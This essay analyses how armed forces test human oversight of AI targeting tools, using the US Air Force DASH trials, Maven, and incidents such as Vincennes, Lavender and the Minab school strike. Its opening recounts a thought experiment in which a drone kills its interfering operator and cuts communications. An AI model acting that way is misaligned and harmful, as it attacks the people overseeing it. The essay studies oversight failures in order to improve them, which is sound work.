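Armed forces run much larger trials than this but publish less about them, so it is worth checking first that a reported trial took place. In May 2023, Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a thought experiment at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London but made it sound like a real simulation. In it, a drone had the task of destroying missile sites, and when its operator interfered, it killed him and cut the communications system. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* recounts that many people, including reporters, believed the story. Hamilton soon explained that nobody had run the simulation, though he called the outcome plausible.

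A reader without technical knowledge could have become suspicious, because a real trial has a date, a place, participants and a record of what the software did, and somebody should be able to supply these details. The US Air Force's DASH trials meet most of this standard, but much of their record is not public.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas where software companies build tools for air battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The Air Force has divided the managers' work into 52 kinds of decision and tests a small part of it at each event.

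In the first trial, in April 2025, the crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article. The table compares this result with those of the two later trials in 2025.

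| Trial | Decision | People alone | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | What actions are possible against something the crew has detected | Baseline | Seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| July | Which weapon to use against a target | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options |
| September | A full plan of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 per cent viable for the best software |

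The July figures come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold increase in speed. But Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the software was 16 times faster. He also reported a thirtyfold increase in the number of solutions, whereas Claude's figures imply about a threefold increase. The two men may have been describing different measurements, but outsiders can't tell without a full report.

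All these figures measure speed and output. To find out what human oversight adds, researchers need to compare the final choices people make using the software with those the software would make alone. Suppose 97 per cent of the software's plans are viable. If 99 per cent of the plans that people approve are viable, their checks are removing most of the bad ones. If the figure is still 97 per cent, the checks achieve nothing, and if it is 95 per cent, people are making things worse. The 97 per cent from September is for the software's plans, and the Air Force's public accounts do not appear to include a figure for the plans people finally chose.

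The software did make errors that needed to be caught. Claude said that not all of the July options were viable. In one type of error, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), one algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

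The improvement to 97 per cent in September may be real, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added events such as closed airfields by hand. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organisers observed no AI hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs. But an error like the one with the infrared weapon would have been less likely to appear if the simulation lacked clouds.

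Officials also reported after the first two trials that the software made errors at about the same rate as people. At that rate, software that produces thirty times as many options also produces thirty times as many bad ones. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person trying to check all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its solutions, so battle managers would look mainly at the top of the list, and oversight would depend on how often they noticed that the top option was wrong.

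Another weakness of the April trial is that every crew worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Letting half the crews start with the software would deal with this. The organisers could also plant a few invalid options near the top of the lists and count how many the crews rejected. Neither change would need much more time or money.

The operators' trust grew during the September trial. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust may have been well founded, since she had noticed that they weren't perfect. Nobody published a comparison of each operator's trust with the accuracy of the tool they used. In an older test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was sure it would endanger him.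 He was able to overrule it, but this alone doesn't show whether he was right to do so.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to produce plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Linking tools also makes checking harder. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right about 73 per cent of the time, and the person who sees the finished plan may not know which step went wrong.

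The Air Force collects data on human operators. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing operators' workload at the July 2026 trial. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the laboratory's lead scientist for the trial as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but it gives no workload figures. Lower workload could help oversight if operators use the spare time for checking, or harm it if they use the time to approve more strikes.

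### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tested AI targeting on a larger scale in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. It now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practise finding, selecting and attacking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets.

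Some field trials use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that US forces also use in operations. It collects data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets in images, and sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell of more than 2,000, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to attack or dismiss a target.

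Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. She studied how the Army managed to build the system, and she does not say what "performance" included. The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Matching the Iraq cell's speed or output would be impressive, but it would not show whether 20 people caught as many mistakes as the cell's 2,000. Some of the 2,000 probably did routine work that software now does better, but others may have noticed errors simply because more people handled each target.

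To meet the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each of the 20 people would have 72 seconds per target if they all did nothing but decide. If only five had the authority to decide, each would have 18 seconds. People can dismiss an empty field quickly, but they need more than 18 seconds to assess a building that may contain a family.

Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. This is encouraging evidence that operators can detect a gradual decline if they know the system well and have someone to tell. But it is a single recollection, and nobody can count the declines the soldiers missed. In an exercise with practice targets, the organisers know what every target really is, so they could record how many wrong targets the software proposed, how many the staff stopped, and at which step.

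### What official tests and legal reviews require

An armed force may have to put a weapon through official tests and a legal review before fielding it. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, a clear interface, and training so that operators and commanders know what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. It also requires new tests if changes, including those made by machine learning, alter how the system operates. It sets no minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch.

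The main treaty rule on legal reviews, Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not mention operators, but if a manufacturer admits that its software often mistakes buses for launchers and says that the operator will correct it, the weapon's lawfulness depends partly on whether operators do so. A careful reviewer would ask for evidence from trials with people. The article refers to a "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets.

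The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses the ministry's own work on responsible AI, which it describes as being at a "formative stage". The ministry's rule book for military AI led 17 of its parts, from the Army to the body that runs its nuclear weapons work, to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Each part has to submit a statement on how it meets the ministry's ethical principles, backed by evidence that others can audit. The report summarises these statements, all of which include a request for better access to people with the right skills. The ministry considers the shortage of qualified staff its most significant challenge. It has also not finished turning general policy into guidance for particular systems.

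The ministry's assessment of its own work is upbeat, as one might expect, which makes its admissions more credible. It covered structures, training and risk management, much as Verdiesen's grid does for the Dutch forces. The ministry published no figures on how well operators supervise any system. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, so that work falls to project teams, who need specialists the ministry is short of.

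### How many clean runs are enough

Even a well-staffed test team cannot prove from a limited number of runs that a crew never misses a wrong target. If testers plant one wrong target in each of 48 simulator runs and the crew catches all 48, it could still miss one in a later run.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching every wrong target in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

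upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 48 runs, the bound is about 6 per cent. The crew may be perfect, but a crew that misses one in 17 wrong targets would still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing none in 48 runs. The table shows how long it would take to collect better evidence if each run lasted 45 minutes, as the practice runs did in the July 2025 DASH trial.

| Runs without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Time in the simulator |
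|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 per cent | 36 hours |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 225 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 22,500 hours |

The difference matters at the speeds the Army wants. If a headquarters makes 1,000 decisions an hour and 3 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong, its crew would face 30 wrong targets an hour. A crew that misses 6 per cent of them would approve nearly two an hour, while one that misses 1 in 1,000 would approve one about every 33 hours. Forty-eight runs without an error are too few to tell these crews apart.

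Testers could save time by planting many wrong targets in each run, but the crew would soon learn to expect them and be more alert than in a real operation. If only one target in 100 is wrong, 3,000 wrong targets require 300,000 recommendations, which would take more than 800 hours at ten seconds each. Errors within a run are also not independent, since a tired crew may miss several in a row. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the testers would need about 4,700 runs to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

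Engineers can reduce the testing burden by using other evidence, such as tests of individual components. This works better for a sensor or a radio than for a tired operator's attention. The formula also applies only if the runs resemble real operations, but an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out.

It also assumes that the system stays the same. The developers of the Maven Smart System worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, which let them fix problems quickly. But a new version may make different mistakes, and the crew may be worse at spotting them. Testers would need more than 30 runs a day, all without a miss, to show that each version's miss rate was below 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrived.

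## How the tests compare with real operations

A good test result is reassuring only if crews behave much the same way in war. Real incidents offer a rough check on this, because they show what a machine reported, what people did with the report, and whether any of the test designs could have exposed the problem beforehand.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US military's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles, had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military code. He had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and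 deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one in which people rejected a correct identification, but the crew does not seem to have distrusted the machine. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. It displayed altitudes, and operators had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack, and the investigators concluded that crew members had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected.

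The aircraft task could not have revealed this, because its participants have no reason to expect an enemy and no colleague reports a wrong altitude to them. A simulator trial with a whole crew might have revealed it if the designers had combined a gunfight, an intelligence warning and an airliner that took off late, as Flight 655 did.

No member of the crew faced discipline. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The Navy had been harsher a year before the shootdown. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, it removed the ship's captain, who had not fired at the jet. A captain in the Gulf in 1988 therefore had a recent example of what could happen to an officer who held fire. No experiment on machine advice has given its participants a similar incentive.

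### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003, an American battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew believed it was diving at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They also had little to check the warning against, because the jet's identification transponder had probably failed and the battery lacked its own links to headquarters.

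On 2 April, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Army had put launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it then fired without anyone ordering it to.

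The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that real missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles, and roughly 31 per cent of its missile warnings would have been false. A crew that had trained mainly on incoming missiles would expect far fewer false warnings.

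A simulator trial could expose this weakness if nearly all the traffic were friendly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote that operational tests before the war had already revealed part of it, the misclassification problem, and that the Army had not dealt with that problem adequately. The British inquiry looked for causes and did not assign blame, and no Patriot operator appears to have been punished.

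### Lavender and the 20-second check

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about whether reviewers did any real checking. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the magazine's claim that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" even though the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

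The Israeli military gave a different account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it was a list of people whom forces could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement did not say how long an examination took.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did in practice. The procedure may have required an "independent examination" that took only 20 seconds. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The military has not published logs of review times and rejections, which would settle much of the dispute.

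If the officers are right about what they checked, the review could have caught few errors, because checking the target's sex reveals a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. A male policeman or aid worker with the same name as a militant would pass. According to Abraham's sources, the army had approved wider use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90 per cent accuracy. That check tested the software but not the reviewers. Planting known errors among the recommendations, as testers could in a simulator, would have shown how many the reviewers caught when they spent 20 seconds on each.

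No public inquiry has established who approved which strikes based on Lavender's output. The case therefore strongly suggests that short checks are a serious risk, but it is weaker evidence of how often they led to wrongful deaths.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

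*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary work. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

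CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source called the report "entirely false", though CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear how long officials had to decide, what made them look again, or whether the analyst or a supervisor faced consequences.

Human oversight worked, but late. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence behind the advice, which participants in the aircraft task cannot do. The earlier readers may not have known that a chatbot was involved. In the Institute for Security and Technology's nuclear exercise, players trusted human advice more than machine advice, but people cannot apply that caution if they do not know that a machine did the analysis.

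Schneider, who helped design the Stanford wargame and once served as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A randomised experiment could test part of this by giving every team the same false report, telling only half of them that AI had written it, and counting how many teams asked for the original intelligence before sending the aircraft.

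### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least 175 people died, many of them young children. A UN fact-finding mission later put the number at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US officials told the *New York Times* that a military investigation had found the United States responsible.

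American forces used AI in the campaign. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The system grew out of a Pentagon project that CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* dates to 2017. Two sources told CBS News that the military had also used Anthropic's language model Claude in the attack (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Sources quoted in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* said that tools of this kind flagged potential targets for commanders.

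Reports of the scale are less consistent. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that American forces struck 1,000. If both figures are right and describe the same targets, commanders accepted nearly every target the software suggested. It seems at least as likely that one of the reports used the number loosely.

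Accounts of the strike on the school come mostly from unnamed officials. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images from years before the attack showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but the change never reached the main targeting database. The inquiry also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. A *Los Angeles Times* report, summarised by The Decoder, likewise describes an analyst's missed note and systems that did not exchange data.

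Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. No public evidence shows whether Claude contributed to that recommendation. It is also unclear what the approving officer saw, how long the officer had to decide, and whether anyone compared recent images with older ones. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but he was not part of the inquiry.

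Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault. It adds that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Lawfare also considers bad data the likely cause, but argues that AI lets such errors spread faster and more widely. These explanations are compatible. People left a false record in a database, and if Bloomberg is right, software turned it into a recommendation. Even an attentive officer with a working veto could have approved that recommendation.

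Oliverio reports that witnesses at the Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Minab illustrates one reason why. If every screen in a headquarters draws on the same outdated record, further approvals add little because each reviewer checks the target against the same mistake.

Most of the test designs would have missed the problem. In an experiment on individual operators, the participant can find the answer in the picture or in memory. A simulator trial of the approving officer would show her approving a wrong target, but the result would wrongly suggest that she needed training. The Dutch grid of duties is more promising, because a researcher filling it in could ask who must correct the database when an analyst notices a new playground. A field trial could then test the answer by giving an analyst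 an image that shows a new playground and tracking whether her note reaches the person who approves the strike.

Accountability has been slow. ProPublica reports that on 7 March President Trump said, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The military opened an investigation that month and interviewed service members involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict (Global Issues, 2026, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and no public report names anyone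 who has faced consequences.

US Central Command tightened its targeting process after the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, added upgrades meant to recheck the underlying intelligence before the system recommends a target. This may well catch old records that a hurried person would miss. However, the new check needs sources other than the faulty database, and officers may look less carefully once they know that software has already checked. Only a trial with planted errors would show whether the staff and the software together catch more errors than before.

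### Conditions missing from the tests

In both the ship and school cases, the error was introduced before the approving officer saw anything. This is probably the most important difference from the experiments on individuals, in which participants received false advice, labelled as advice, moments before deciding. Those experiments provide little evidence about how an officer would decide when the map, database and intelligence summary all contain the same error.

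Real operations also put some people in danger, depending on where they are. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery thought they were about to be hit, so they had a strong reason to fire. An analyst reviewing names for a strike in Gaza faced no such danger from the person on the screen. Participants in Holbrook's drone task had no reason to fear for their lives either, so that kind of test may predict the analyst's behaviour better than the crews'.

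A high volume of recommendations often comes with pressure from superiors. Abraham's sources said that their superiors constantly demanded more targets. Schuler notes that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the military an "AI-first" force. An officer who keeps sending recommendations back might reasonably worry about seeming to obstruct that strategy. The experiments on individuals left out rank, and a null result from a wargame with a single recommendation can't show how advisers would behave after a month of demands for more targets.

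A single team working through 1,000 targets one after another in a day would have 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target on the first day in Iran may have been very different, because many teams could work at once and planners probably prepared some targets long in advance. Fatigue is even harder to assess. It is a plausible factor in any long campaign, but no public account of these incidents measures it, and the practice runs in the Air Force's trials lasted only 45 minutes.

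Secrecy within an armed force also makes checking harder. An officer may not have permission to see the intercept behind a report, or may work on a system that cannot open another unit's files. Most experiments show participants all the information they are allowed to use on one screen, so they don't have to decide whether a doubt justifies calling another headquarters.

Enemies also try to fool sensors. A Ukrainian interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. The outlet also cites Pentagon data from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are old by the standards of AI and do not cover the version used in Iran. There is no public evidence that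 enemy deception caused any of the failures described here, which arose from a late airliner, a faulty transponder and an old database.

A test without the pressure of real operations may overestimate how well an organisation catches mistakes, but removing every source of help may have the opposite effect. Participants in the aircraft task work alone, whereas real officers can sometimes ask a lawyer, delay the strike or demand the original intelligence. The ship incident ended without a boarding because officials demanded the original intelligence.

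### Why incidents are a biased sample

A handful of incidents can't show how often human oversight fails, because investigators and journalists study cases where something went badly wrong or nearly did. When an officer rejects a wrong target, there is usually no reason for anyone to write about it.

The invented example below shows why this matters. Two headquarters use different software, and each makes five bad strikes in a year.

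| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets the software proposed | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong targets the officers stopped | 95 | 5 |
| Bad strikes | 5 | 5 |

The officers in A caught 95 per cent of the errors and those in B caught half, but an outsider who counted only bad strikes would think that oversight was equally good in both. A government that disciplined both groups equally would be punishing some of its best reviewers for the faults of their software.

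Minab has the same problem, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets in the 1,000 strikes were wrong, or how many bad recommendations officers rejected beforehand. If the school was the only mistake, the error rate would be 0.1 per cent, which might be lower than in earlier wars. The strike on the school became widely known because many children died there in daylight. A strike on an empty shed listed in the database as a radar station would probably have attracted no attention, even if the cause had been the same.

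Famous successes are also unrepresentative. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be false and did not pass it on. He was right, and his story is now the standard argument for keeping a person in the loop. But his case doesn't show how many officers in his position would have reported the warning.

Armed forces also withhold much of the evidence. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. The assessments describe flawed intelligence and rushed targeting, including a strike in which a child was mistaken for an object. None of the deadly failures the newspaper cites led to a finding of wrongdoing. The assessments cover only cases that someone reported, and the military was assessing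 its own strikes.

Inquiries can also mislead because investigators know the outcome. The altitude readings on the Vincennes look decisive to someone who knows that the aircraft was an airliner, but the crew saw them as a few numbers among many during a gunfight. Reviewers would be less biased if they judged a mixture of good and bad decisions without being told the outcomes, but this requires access to records of decisions that went well.

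Incidents are useful despite these limits. One case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and a detailed inquiry can reveal a mechanism that no experimenter had thought of. The ship report, for instance, showed that when software puts the result of an analysis into a familiar format, the software's part in the analysis can go unnoticed.

### The case for not waiting

The main argument for exercises is that they can expose weaknesses in oversight without anyone being killed. In a war, when a crew stops a strike on a wrong target, the error may never be recorded, so commanders would learn of a weakness only from a bad strike, if at all. In a simulator, testers can also change the display or the procedure and run the trial again.

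Waiting also produces lessons too late. Almost eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the military had already changed the software and the procedures. Investigators who study an older version may learn little about how crews use the current one.

The Vincennes accident led the US Navy to begin a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers used simulated combat to study the problem exposed by the accident with many Navy crews. They developed new team training and displays that set out the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat.

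Exercises may give false comfort, because a ministry can choose an easy scenario, publish a good score and cite it when a real strike goes wrong. Testers can partly guard against this by including disguised versions of past incidents. If every crew easily handles a disguised version of the 1988 Vincennes incident, crews may have improved since then, or the test may lack the noise, fear and false expectation that made the original so hard. Testers could find out which by adding those conditions one at a time until crews begin to make mistakes.
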